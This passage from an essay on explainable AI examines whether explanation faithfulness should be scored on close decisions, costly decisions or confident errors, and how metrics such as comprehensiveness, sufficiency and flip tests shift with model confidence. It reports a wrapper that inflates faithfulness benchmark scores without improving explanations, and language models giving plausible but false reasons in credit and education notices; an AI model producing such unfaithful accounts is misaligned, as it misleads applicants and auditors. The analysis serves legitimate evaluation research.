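Beyond that distance, the difference is zero. On these assumptions, faithfulness matters equally for all decisions within d of the threshold and not at all for the rest. That is a good reason to define close decisions as those within d of the threshold and score them as one group.

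The calculation assumes that a faithful explanation is informative, which is not always true. To learn anything about the applicant from the model's reasons, the officer has to know whether those reasons are good. The officer may trust the score more if the model relied on a recent missed payment, and less if it relied on the applicant's postcode.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) raises a more basic problem. Software computes an explanation from the input features and the model's prediction, so a perfectly rational reviewer who already has both learns nothing new from it. For that reviewer, d is zero at every margin. Explanations can help only people who have not fully used the information they have, which describes most busy loan officers. It is less certain that explanations help such people in practice. The paper cites a review of 370 studies of AI-assisted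 decisions, in which adding explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

### Where the argument fails

Explanations do not always change people's judgments by a small, fixed amount. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a developer who uses the explanation of a wrong prediction to find that the model relied on a spurious feature, one with no real connection to the outcome. A discovery like that can lead someone to override even a very confident output.

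Suppose the model gives an applicant a default probability of 0.85. In one case out of 20, the explanation shows that the model relied mainly on which version of the application form the applicant used, and the officer lowers the probability to 0.10. In the other 19 cases, the officer raises it to about 0.89 and still refuses the loan. With the same costs as before, lending to the applicant at 0.10 has an expected cost of 0.40, while refusing would cost 0.90. The explanation saves 0.50 in that case, or 0.025 on average across all 20. If an unfaithful explanation had cited high debts instead, the officer would have missed the problem.

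That is only a fifth of the 0.125 that an explanation was worth at p = 0.25, but easy decisions are far more common. If the 900 easy decisions in the earlier test set were all like this one, their explanations would be worth 22.5 in total, compared with 12.5 for 100 close decisions at p = 0.25. The totals would be equal if the explanations of easy decisions exposed a spurious feature in about one case in 36. Above that rate, a developer could reasonably prefer method B, which does better on easy decisions.

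Models do make confident mistakes far from any boundary they have learned. *Adaptive Ensemble Prediction for Deep Neural Networks based on Confidence Level* (2017) found that a classifier can fail to learn a boundary between classes, for example because it lacks suitable training data. It then assigns high probability to wrong answers, and a test of close decisions will not include these mistakes.

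Medical threshold models have a related weakness. They treat a test as either positive or negative, with fixed error rates, although many tests return a range of values. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that this simplification leads to too little testing. Treating every explanation as a change of fixed size d could similarly make the range in which explanations matter look narrower than it is.

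Some decisions have no threshold. A lender that sets each borrower's interest rate according to risk will change the rate slightly whenever its risk estimate changes slightly. De Lara and Gossner show that when the best action varies smoothly like this, the value of information grows roughly with the square of the change in belief. Explanations could then be useful for every borrower, and there would be no close decisions to measure separately.

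The argument also assumes that the reader of the explanation can change the decision, which an applicant who receives a refusal notice can't do directly. Shanklin and colleagues describe two purposes of these notices: to help people improve their applications or correct errors, and to discourage discrimination. An applicant refused at 0.31 may have a better chance of approval next time than one refused at 0.85, and so may benefit more from accurate advice. But if the lender refused someone because of a protected characteristic, an accurate notice matters just as much at 0.85 as at 0.31. The official interpretation of the rule allows creditors to choose reasons by comparing the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark, but it does not limit the duty of accuracy to people who nearly passed.

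Even among close decisions, an explanation's value depends on the stakes. The value formula is proportional to c₁ + c₂, so multiplying both costs by ten leaves the threshold at 0.2 but makes every useful explanation worth ten times as much. An explanation at p = 0.28 is worth 0.50 when the costs are 10 and 40, while one exactly at the threshold is worth 0.25 when the costs are 1 and 4. An auditor who ranked these two decisions by margin alone would check the less valuable explanation first.

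## The case for measuring costly decisions and confident errors instead

A wrongly refused mortgage does an applicant more harm than a wrongly refused credit card, even if the mortgage decision was not close. The third position is that auditors should select explanations by the harm an unfaithful one could do, rather than by how close the decision was. On this view, the explanations that matter most are those of wrong outputs and of decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

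An auditor could give each explanation a weight:

weight = chance that the output is wrong × cost of the error × chance that a faithful explanation would get it corrected

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose default probability is above 0.30, and its model's probabilities are accurate. It refuses a credit card to an applicant at 0.31 and a mortgage to an applicant at 0.60, who would have repaid with probabilities 0.69 and 0.40. A wrong refusal does 1 unit of harm to the first applicant and 50 to the second, and a faithful explanation would get one wrong refusal in ten corrected. The explanations' weights are then 0.69 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.069 for the credit card and 0.40 × 50 × 0.1 = 2.0 for the mortgage. The mortgage explanation matters about 29 times as much, although that decision is 30 times as far from the threshold. The value formula in the previous section, which assumed small changes in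 the reader's estimate, could give the mortgage explanation no value.

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A system makes the same wrong diagnosis for a man and a woman with identical symptoms. The system's explanation for the woman reveals the error and her doctor catches it, but its explanation for the man falsely emphasises relevant symptoms, so his doctor trusts the diagnosis. The harm is the same whether the model was 55% or 99% confident.

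### Errors far from the threshold

The earlier test set has 100 close decisions and 900 easy ones. If a model's confidence matches its accuracy and averages 0.55 on the close decisions and 0.95 on the easy ones, the model will make about 45 errors in each group. An auditor who scores only close decisions will miss half of the errors. If the model is instead overconfident and gets only 90% of the easy decisions right, the easy group will contain 90 of the 135 errors, or two thirds.

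Human review could make the imbalance worse, because people follow confident advice more readily. If reviewers catch half of the errors on close decisions but only a tenth on easy ones, about 23 errors on close decisions and 41 on easy ones will get through, even with the accurate model.

But nearly half of close decisions are wrong, compared with one in 20 easy ones, so someone who has to read explanations to find errors should start with the close decisions. An auditor with a labelled test set doesn't need to choose where to start, because the labels already show which outputs are wrong and software can score all of their explanations.

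Outside a test set, the errors may be impossible to identify. A lender never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid. It can only estimate the number of wrong refusals, most obviously from the model's own scores. If those scores are accurate, 69 of every 100 applicants refused at a predicted default risk of 0.31 would have repaid, compared with 15 of every 100 refused at 0.85. An auditor who relies on this estimate will therefore focus on the close decisions again, and will miss any group of applicants for whom the model is confidently wrong, because their scores are misleading.

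### What happened when researchers included wrong answers

Researchers often leave inputs that the model gets wrong out of faithfulness tests, as the image benchmark described earlier did. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) included them in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, and criticised an earlier study of language models by Madsen and colleagues for excluding misclassified inputs, which can make up more than half of a dataset.

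Fayyaz and colleagues had language models classify short texts. They identified the words behind each answer, either by asking the model to name them or by calculating attributions from its gradients. They masked those words and counted how often the model's decision changed. When the model was wrong, they tested the explanation of its own answer, not of the correct one.

One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The open models were close to random guessing on this task before Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned them (trained them further on examples of it). The table shows how often the models changed their answers. Saliency is one of the gradient-based attribution methods.

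| Model | Flips after masking the words that saliency ranked highest | Flips after masking every word of both sentences | The same, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.0% | 2.3% | 66.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4% | 0.3% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.3% | 69.7% | 77.3% |

Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 gave the same answer about 299 times out of 300 even when it could see neither sentence. When the masking could also cover the instructions, removing the highest-ranked words changed at least 97% of Mistral's and Llama-2's answers. In one example, Llama-2 wrongly answered "entailment", and the attribution fell mostly on that word in the instructions, which listed it as a possible answer. An explanation that named words from the two sentences would have been unfaithful for nearly every input, even if those words looked sensible.

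Most of these answers were wrong, and they would have stayed the same under almost any change to the sentences. The errors were therefore not close in any practical sense. This doesn't prove that the model was confident in them, because flip rates don't measure the probability it assigned to each answer. A model that ignores its input could have a narrow margin every time and still never change its answer.

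The results also don't show that explanations of wrong answers are less faithful than explanations of right ones. Only about one in 300 of Llama-2's answers flipped, so its correct answers must have been almost as unresponsive as its wrong ones. Fayyaz and colleagues concluded that low accuracy may explain inconclusive results in earlier work, and they recommend testing faithfulness after fine-tuning. In their fine-tuned models, attributions generally did better than the words the models named themselves. On the sentence task, masking the words chosen by saliency flipped 51% of Mistral's answers, while masking the same number of words chosen by the model flipped at most 40%. But on a smaller set of medical biographies, the model's own choices did slightly better than the best attribution method for two of the three models.

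Fine-tuning changed how the models worked as well as how often they were right, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of including errors. To isolate it, researchers would have to score right and wrong answers separately on the same model. The chain-of-thought study mentioned earlier split answers this way, and its automatic measures stopped working on the wrong ones.

### Gaps between groups of people

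Harm also depends on who bears it. An auditor can split explanations by the sex, race or age of the person affected without knowing which outputs were wrong.

Balagopalan and colleagues found the 21% shortfall in fidelity for the worst-served racial group when they used LIME to explain a neural network that predicted bar exam results. Fidelity here is the share of the network's decisions that the explanation model reproduced. For a logistic regression model on the same data, the gap was only 2.0 percentage points. SHAP's gaps were zero when it used every feature, because its scores then reproduce the model's output exactly. Gaps appeared once the number of features was limited, as it is in a refusal notice that gives only the main reasons. *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, which used a wider range of measures, found that SHAP and integrated gradients were among the methods more likely to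 show group gaps.

Some of these gaps between groups might arise because some groups have more decisions close to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the explanation model's score is off by 0.05, the decision can change for someone at 0.52 but not for someone at 0.90. A group with more close decisions would therefore have lower fidelity even if the approximation errors were the same size for everyone. Comparing the groups at similar distances from the threshold would show how much of the gap remains.

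Balagopalan and colleagues also proved that errors that differ between groups can hide discrimination. Suppose a model refuses 40% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group, while an explanation model predicts rates of 35% and 25%. The errors of −5 and +5 points average to zero, but the explanation model shows a gap of 10 points instead of 20. In general, the error in the gap equals the difference between the two groups' average errors.

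Dhaini and colleagues tested six attribution methods on five small language models, partly with pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words such as "he" and "she". Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, metric and training run, 72.4% showed a statistically significant gender gap, and 54.8% showed a gap of at least 0.2 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect. These totals cover the stability and complexity of explanations as well as their faithfulness. For the faithfulness measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency alone, 63% of runs had significant gaps on a dataset about reoffending and 71.5% on one about gender stereotypes. When the researchers partly masked words instead of removing them, those figures fell below 40% and 20%, so much of the gap depended on the test.

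Gaps can also arise when software turns attributions into ordinary language. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, studied 400 people whom models had scored unfavourably in credit, employment and education datasets. They gave five language models each person's details and three highest-ranked SHAP features, asked for an explanation in plain English, and checked every explanation against the SHAP scores. This measured whether the text matched the attribution, but did not test the attribution against the model.

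The two most expensive language models got the direction of a feature's influence right 98.6% and 94.4% of the time, and neither showed a gap in faithfulness between groups. The two smallest were right 71–76% of the time, and most of their mistakes sounded reasonable. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but gpt-4o-mini presented it as a weakness in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men were in that experience range, and the model described the most important feature correctly for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

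Hiding protected characteristics from the language model didn't solve this, because the errors came from other facts about the person. Relabelling young employees as older left the model's accuracy on them almost unchanged (34% and 32%). When the researchers withheld these characteristics, 84.2% of the values gpt-4o-mini stated for women were correct, down from 95.6%.

Thresholds may explain some of the false reasons. The education model flagged students for remedial classes if their probability of failing was above 0.1. For a third of the flagged students, the three highest-ranked features all counted in their favour. Two of the language models then invented weaknesses, such as past difficulties for students who had never failed a class. With a threshold that low, a student can be flagged despite a mostly good record, and a language model may make up the kind of bad reasons that usually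 accompany a flag.

### Who reads the explanations

Some systems send low-confidence outputs to people and act on the rest automatically. The reviewers then mostly read explanations of uncertain decisions, which is a reason to score those explanations separately. But these systems act on confident errors without review, so no reviewer reads the explanations for those errors unless somebody complains.

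A queue based on confidence can also miss close decisions when the threshold isn't 0.5. At the lender with a threshold of 0.30, the queue would send an applicant scored 0.49 to an officer before one scored 0.31, who is much closer to approval.

Some laws entitle people to explanations of clear-cut decisions as well as close ones. The American duty to give reasons, described earlier, covers refused applicants at every score. In the European Union, the AI Act classes credit scoring, education and employment as high-risk uses. Article 86, as Van den Bulck and colleagues quote it, gives people affected by decisions based on such systems a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

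Suppose a lender refuses 300 applications, 40 of them within 0.05 of the threshold, and explains each refusal to the applicant. It also sends explanations of those 40 refusals, and of 40 equally close approvals, to its staff. All 80 explanations the staff read are of close decisions, but 260 of the 300 that applicants read are not. The lender should therefore report faithfulness on close decisions for its staff and on all refusals for its applicants.

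Applicants may also be the only people who can spot a confident error. If the model relied on a bankruptcy that belongs to someone with the same name, the applicant will recognise the mistake if the notice mentions it. If an unfaithful notice cites high debts instead, the applicant has no reason to complain, and the lender may never find out about the error. But accurate reasons are not always enough. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that even if attributions are equally good for every group, some groups may be less able to understand and act on them.

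### Whether explanations improve decisions at high and low confidence

If explanations are most useful on close decisions, they should change people's decisions more when the model is unsure. If confident errors matter more, explanations should help people resist confident but wrong advice. Recent experiments give little support to either prediction.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications each. Some had no help, some saw an AI's prediction, and others also saw one of four types of explanation. People followed the AI more, and found the task less demanding, when its confidence was high rather than low. People who saw feature-based explanations, the type that SHAP and LIME produce, were no more accurate than those in the other conditions. Counterfactual explanations,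 which describe what would have changed the decision, improved overall accuracy, but people found them harder to understand.

The type of explanation may matter more when the model is confidently wrong. Cau and Spano describe an earlier stock-trading experiment by Cau. When the AI was highly confident, people followed its wrong advice more often if the explanation gave similar examples than if it gave features or rules.

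*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which each person judged eight claims. They saw the AI's verdict, its certainty and two documents as evidence. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third no explanation. The researchers varied both how certain the AI was and whether it was right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to cover the same experiment, reports people's confidence in their own decisions, rated from 1 to 7.

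| AI's certainty | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5.87 | 5.88 | 5.88 |
| Low | 5.68 | 5.52 | 5.68 |

Leaving other effects aside, the AI's certainty accounted for 12% of the variation in people's confidence. The type of explanation accounted for about 0.4%, which was not statistically significant. People were slightly less confident when the AI was wrong, an effect that accounted for 3%. These figures measure only confidence, which can increase without people making better decisions.

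That happened in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). People first answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 48.8%, but the explanation added nothing to the gain from the prediction. After the explanation, only their confidence rose, from 3.61 to 3.81. When the AI's recommendation conflicted with their own answer, each extra point of initial confidence lowered their odds of adopting it by about 42%. A decision that is close for the model may not be close for the reviewer, and an auditor who selects decisions by the model's margin can't tell when the two differ.

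High stakes did not make explanations more effective in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions. Its 48 participants agreed with the AI 58.85% of the time without explanations of the model's fairness and 56.61% of the time with them. The difference was about 0.15 standard deviations and not statistically significant. These rates combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so even a large fall in agreement would not have shown that people were making better decisions.

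Explanations can change how people check a decision without changing the result. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to see where people looked as they considered an AI's advice on shifts. Explanations drew their attention away from the shift plan and apparently replaced some of their own checking, but did not change how much of the advice they accepted. If people look at the explanation instead of the evidence, an unfaithful explanation could do harm whether or not the decision is close.

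The loan and fact-checking experiments compared types of explanation rather than faithful and unfaithful explanations, so more faithful explanations might have helped. But the claim that unfaithful explanations cause bad decisions needs its own evidence. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer and estimated that gaps in fidelity could cause over 200 wrong decisions a year among 60,000 American applicants. They took the officer's chances of deciding correctly from experiments on a different task. If explanations affect admissions officers as little as they affected people in the newer loan and fact-checking experiments, the true number would be much lower.

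### Withholding explanations near the boundary

Close decisions also attract people who want to cheat. In *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider an organisation that explains its model by publishing anonymous examples of past applicants and the decisions they received. Other applicants can use these examples to work out where the boundary lies and then misreport their details. Large changes would cost too much or be too risky, so only applicants near the boundary can change their decision. Yan and Zhang propose margin-distancing, which means withholding every example whose margin is below some cutoff.

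In their simplest case, each applicant has one score between 0 and 1, and the model approves everyone above a secret threshold. Let x⁻ be the highest published score that led to a refusal and x⁺ the lowest that led to an approval. An applicant whose true score x lies between them knows only that the threshold does too, and considers every position equally likely. Claiming a higher score x′ raises the applicant's estimated chance of approval by

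(min(x′, x⁺) − x) / (x⁺ − x⁻)

If the closest published examples are at 0.48 and 0.52, someone at 0.49 who claims 0.52 gains 0.03/0.04, or 75 percentage points. If the organisation withholds everything between 0.40 and 0.60, the same lie gains 0.03/0.20, or 15 points. An applicant who would lie only for a gain above 30 points would then report honestly. Yan and Zhang proved that withholding more examples always makes cheating less attractive for one class of linear models, under idealised assumptions about the applicants, but they also showed that this is not true of every model.

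Yan and Zhang count any change an applicant makes as cheating, even paying off a debt, which makes the applicant a better risk. An American lender also couldn't use their argument to withhold the reasons it must by law give a refused applicant, although it could stop publishing examples. Yan and Zhang propose margin-distancing but don't show that lenders use it.

If organisations did adopt it, outside auditors would see only the published explanations, so their average would leave out the decisions nearest the boundary. A regulator with access to the model could still generate the missing explanations and score them privately.

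### Checking every explanation

An applicant cannot learn whether the reasons they were given are accurate from any group average, whether it covers close decisions, errors or people of the same sex. Someone who believes every person is owed accurate reasons would therefore want each explanation checked, much as researchers labelled single chains of thought.

Even when average accuracy is high, many people can still be given a false reason. The second-best language model in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study described the direction of a feature's influence correctly 94.4% of the time. If its errors were independent, about one explanation in six would get the direction wrong for at least one of its three main features. For the best model, which was correct 98.6% of the time, the same calculation gives about one in 24.

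Checking explanations like these one at a time is practical. Van den Bulck and colleagues used another language model to extract the claims in each explanation, without showing it the right answers, and then compared the claims with the SHAP scores. They inspected 100 of the extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct. Only one of the six errors concerned the direction of a feature. A lender could run the same check on every notice before sending it and rewrite those that failed.

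That check can catch a notice that misreports the SHAP scores, but not SHAP scores that misrepresent the model. To catch the second kind of error, the lender would have to change the applicant's details and measure how the model's output changes. In the image experiments described earlier, scores from such tests were unreliable for single inputs. The lender would also have to decide what counts as a passing score, and a comprehensiveness of 0.10 might mean something different for an applicant at 0.31 than for one at 0.85.

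## Whether a faithfulness score means the same at every confidence level

If an auditor scores close and easy decisions separately and finds a gap, the explanations may be worse in one group, or the score may behave differently at different confidence levels and produce a gap between equally good explanations. This problem affects all three positions. A separate score for close decisions misleads if the gap comes from the metric, an average misleads if it combines scores from different scales, and confident errors all fall at the high end of the confidence range.

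### The same feature at two levels of confidence

Many classifiers add up evidence from the features and convert the total into a probability at the end. With two classes, the total is the log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds of a probability is 0 at 0.5 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. A probability of 0.55 corresponds to log-odds of 0.20, and 0.990 corresponds to 4.60. Suppose a model gives those two probabilities to two inputs, each input has a feature that adds 1 to the log-odds, and each explanation names that feature. Removing the feature from the first input lowers 0.55 to 0.31, a fall of 0.24, and flips the decision. Removing it from the second lowers 0.990 only to 0.973, a fall of 0.017, and the decision stays the same. Comprehensiveness, which measures this fall, is about 14 times as high for the close decision, although both explanations are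 equally correct.

| Log-odds removed | Fall from 0.55 | Fall from 0.990 | Which decisions flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.003 | Only the close one |
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.017 | Only the close one |
| 3 | 0.493 | 0.159 | Only the close one |
| 6 | 0.547 | 0.793 | Both |

The close decision scores higher on comprehensiveness until the named features contribute about 4.8 units. Above that, the confident decision scores higher, because the close decision's probability can fall by at most 0.55.

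Sufficiency has the opposite bias for small omissions. Suppose each explanation names every feature except one worth 1 unit. Keeping only the named features then lowers the probability by the same 0.24 on the close decision and 0.017 on the confident one. Lower sufficiency scores are better, so the same omission looks much worse on the close decision.

Flip tests are too easy on close decisions. A feature worth 0.3 units has little influence, but removing it lowers the probability from 0.55 to 0.48 and flips the decision. An explanation that named this feature and missed another worth 3 units would pass. On the confident decision, an explanation that named the feature worth 3 units would fail, because removing that feature doesn't flip the decision.

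Easy decisions make average sufficiency look good in this example because the falls on them are tiny. Critics of averaging sometimes say that easy cases inflate the average, which is true here of sufficiency but not of comprehensiveness or the flip rate. Suppose the earlier test set of 900 easy and 100 close decisions has the easy ones at 0.990 and the close ones at 0.55, and every explanation names one feature worth 1 unit. Average comprehensiveness is then 0.039, and 61% of it comes from the close decisions. The flip rate is 10%, and every flip comes from a close decision.

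Moving the operating threshold can make comprehensiveness lower on close decisions, because the size of the fall depends on the probability, while a flip depends on the distance to the threshold. The bank described earlier blocks a card payment when the fraud probability is above 0.90. For a payment at 0.91, removing a reason worth 1 unit for blocking it lowers that probability by 0.12 and reverses the decision. For a payment at 0.50, which the bank lets through by a wide margin, removing an equally strong reason for letting it through lowers the probability that it is genuine by 0.23, but the bank still lets it through.

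Some researchers remove features one at a time and record how often the prediction has changed. This reduces the bias of flip tests but doesn't remove it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, from November 2026, still defines both comprehensiveness and sufficiency this way. If two inputs each have ten features worth 1 unit apiece, every ranking of those features is equally right. But a decision at 0.55 flips after one removal and a decision at 0.990 after five, so the prediction has changed at 100% of the steps for the first input and 60% for the second.

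### Raising scores by changing confidence

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that comprehensiveness must lie between c − 1 and c, where c is the model's confidence in its original prediction. The best possible score is therefore 0.55 for one of the two inputs above and 0.99 for the other. Sufficiency has the same limits, but lower is better, so its best possible scores are −0.45 and −0.01 respectively.

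They then showed how far a developer could inflate the scores without improving the explanations. Because a text with words missing looks different from a whole one, they could train a detector to recognise whether a text was whole, contained only the highlighted words, or lacked them. They wrapped this detector around an ordinary classifier. The wrapped model returned the classifier's usual probabilities for whole texts. When it detected only the highlighted words, it gave the predicted class a probability of 1, and when it detected that those words were missing, it gave that class a probability of 0.

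On film reviews, the wrapper left predictions on whole reviews unchanged, and the highlighted words stayed the same too. Comprehensiveness rose sharply for every method:

| Source of the highlighted words | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Randomly chosen words scored higher with the wrapper than the words LIME chose did without it. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average because the original model was already 85.8% confident when it was given only the highlighted words, which left less room for improvement.

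The wrapped model is arguably a different model, and its output does collapse when the highlighted words are removed, but only on altered texts that no user would submit. Because the trick is deliberate, it doesn't show that scores from models that haven't been manipulated are this far off. The main concern for an auditor comparing margins is the limiting case, in which a perfect detector gives every explanation a comprehensiveness of exactly c. Close decisions would then score about 0.55 and confident ones about 0.99, even if all the explanations were random.

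A developer can also change the scores without a detector. Doubling every log-odds in a two-class model changes neither the predicted classes at a threshold of 0.5 nor the order of the features' effects. In the example with the feature worth 1 unit, comprehensiveness would rise from 0.24 to 0.43 on the close decision and fall from 0.017 to 0.0007 on the confident one. Developers often rescale log-odds like this to make confidence match accuracy. Two models that make identical decisions for identical reasons could therefore show very different gaps in score between close decisions and confident ones.

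### Normalising by the effect of removing everything

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) proposed an early correction in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. They measured the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of words that people had highlighted, and some of the results made no sense. One dataset contained Wikipedia comments that people had checked for personal attacks. Harmless comments had nothing to highlight, but the model also predicted "no attack" for an empty text, so highlighting nothing scored 0.971 out of 1 on their version of sufficiency, in which higher is better.

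Their solution was to compare each score with the effect of deleting the whole text, which they call the null difference:

null difference = p(x) − p(empty input)

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / null difference

They set negative falls to zero and limit both normalised scores to between 0 and 1. With RoBERTa, the most accurate of their four model types, normalisation sharply lowered the sufficiency of the harmless comments. It also evened out comprehensiveness between the two classes of a fact-checking dataset, where the gap had come from the model's tendency to favour one answer. Gaps between classes remained for film reviews and reading comprehension, so the model's default answer could not explain those.

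The correction also removed most of a strange pattern in which weaker models seemed to get better explanations. Before normalisation, human highlights had lower sufficiency with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or random forests on five of the six datasets. But one weak model, a logistic regression for short film-review snippets, still had very high scores after normalisation. Carton and colleagues traced this to the model's low confidence. It often gave its predicted class a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, so the null differences were small, and dividing by them produced large scores.

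Close decisions in any model have the same problem. If the model gives an empty input a probability of 0.50, the null difference is 0.05 for the decision at 0.55 and 0.49 for the one at 0.990. Removing the feature worth 1 unit gives a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.24/0.05 = 4.8, cut to 1, for the close decision and 0.017/0.49 = 0.03 for the confident one. Normalising has doubled the ratio between them, from 14 to 29. A feature worth only 0.2 units would be enough to give the close decision the maximum score of 1. If the model gave the empty input a probability of 0.60 for the same class, the close decision's null difference would be zero and its score would be undefined.

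This happens because close decisions often combine strong evidence on both sides. Deleting everything removes both sides and changes little, but deleting only the evidence in favour changes a lot. Carton and colleagues designed null differences to correct for a model's default answer, which they can do, but they can't put close and confident decisions on the same scale. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses the same correction to compare models and tasks, so its scores could have the same problem when a model has low confidence.

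### Normalising by the best and worst possible rankings

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use a different measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). They remove features one at a time in order of attribution score and average the falls in the model's output over all the steps. Removing the highest-ranked features first gives comprehensiveness, and removing the lowest-ranked first gives their version of sufficiency.

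They illustrate the problem with two simple models that add up four features. One gives the features weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Perfectly correct attributions get a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, only because the second relies on fewer features. Edin and colleagues therefore search for the orders of removal that produce the highest and lowest AOPC on each input, and rescale:

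normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Correct attributions now score 1 for both models. Trying every order is impossible for long inputs, so the software normally keeps only the few most promising partial orders at each step. When it kept five, a text of 100 features took about a minute on one high-end processor, or roughly 17 hours for 1,000 texts. One dataset of news articles needed 1,000 partial orders instead of five.

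The limits varied a great deal. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that had compared such scores across models. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same, to measure how much normalisation changed the order of models and of attribution methods.

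| Dataset | Order of models, comprehensiveness | Order of models, sufficiency | Order of methods, comprehensiveness | Order of methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The correction changed the ranking of the methods little, so a developer who only wants the best method for one model can usually skip it. Comparing close with easy decisions is more like comparing two models, because the limits also differ between inputs.

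Normalised AOPC removes the limit that the model's confidence puts on the score, but it doesn't make intermediate scores fully comparable. Suppose an input has three features worth 1.5, 1 and 0.5 units of log-odds, and the explanation wrongly ranks the 1-unit feature first. Comprehensiveness is 0.40 if the model starts at a probability of 0.55, and 0.09 if it starts at 0.990. Normalisation changes these scores to 0.71 and 0.82, which removes most of the gap, but the same mistake now scores slightly worse on the close decision.

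Normalising also brings back the problem of small denominators, this time for confident decisions. In this example, the raw scores of the best and worst rankings differ by 0.11 on the close decision and only 0.03 on the confident one. An error of 0.01 in the raw score from an unnatural input would change the normalised score by about 0.09 for the close decision and 0.32 for the confident one.

Edin and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that flip tests share the weakness they found in AOPC, because a model that relies on few features needs fewer removals before its prediction changes.

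### Tests that use shifts in probability instead of flips

Researchers who study language models' own explanations discovered the bias of flip tests independently. A test from 2023 inserts a random adjective or adverb into a question. If the model's answer changes and its explanation doesn't mention the new word, the explanation counts as unfaithful. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) objected that this test counts an insertion as important if it moves a probability from 49% to 51%, but not if it moves it from 1% to 49%. They also noticed that a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation.

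They replaced flips with the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before and after the insertion:

distance = ½ × (sum over all classes of |probability after − probability before|)

The score is the correlation between how far a word moves the model's prediction and whether the explanation mentions that word. In one example, a text describes four horses pulling a carriage, and the model has to say whether the horses are scrawny. Calling them "joyous" moved the prediction by 0.70, from "can't tell" to "no", and the explanation mentioned the word.

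The new score reversed the order of two datasets for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The old test found fewer unfaithful explanations on a set of common-sense questions (24.1%) than on a set of sentence pairs (29.3%). But the new score, a correlation, was lower on the common-sense questions (0.083) than on the sentence pairs (0.411). Explanations of the common-sense answers repeated much of the question, so they mentioned unimportant words nearly as often as important ones.

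The distance handles margins only somewhat better. With two classes, it equals the change in probability, so a word worth 1 unit of log-odds still counts for 0.24 at 0.55 and 0.017 at 0.990. If a model correctly mentioned the word both times, the second mention would look trivial. Siegel and colleagues chose this distance partly because it gives little weight to shifts between very small probabilities, which rarely affect the answer. That is sensible for someone interested in answers, but it means the same change in log-odds counts for less on confident inputs than on close ones.

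The switch from flips to probabilities may also have mattered less than the title suggests. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models and calculated the correlation using flips instead of probability shifts. This simpler score accounted for 92% of the variation in the probability-based one, while the original flip test accounted for only 9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from penalising explanations that mention everything. Most insertions barely changed the probabilities, and when models explained before answering, their confidence was higher and intermediate shifts were even rarer. Probability shifts and flips could disagree more on close decisions, where intermediate shifts should be more common.

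Correlations also depend on how rare flips are, a weakness that matters for margins. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of a 72-billion-parameter model. Suppose explanations mention 80% of the words that cause a flip and 20% of those that don't, on both close and easy questions. If 20% of insertions flip the answer on close questions and 1% on easy ones, the correlation is 0.51 on the close questions and 0.15 on the easy ones.

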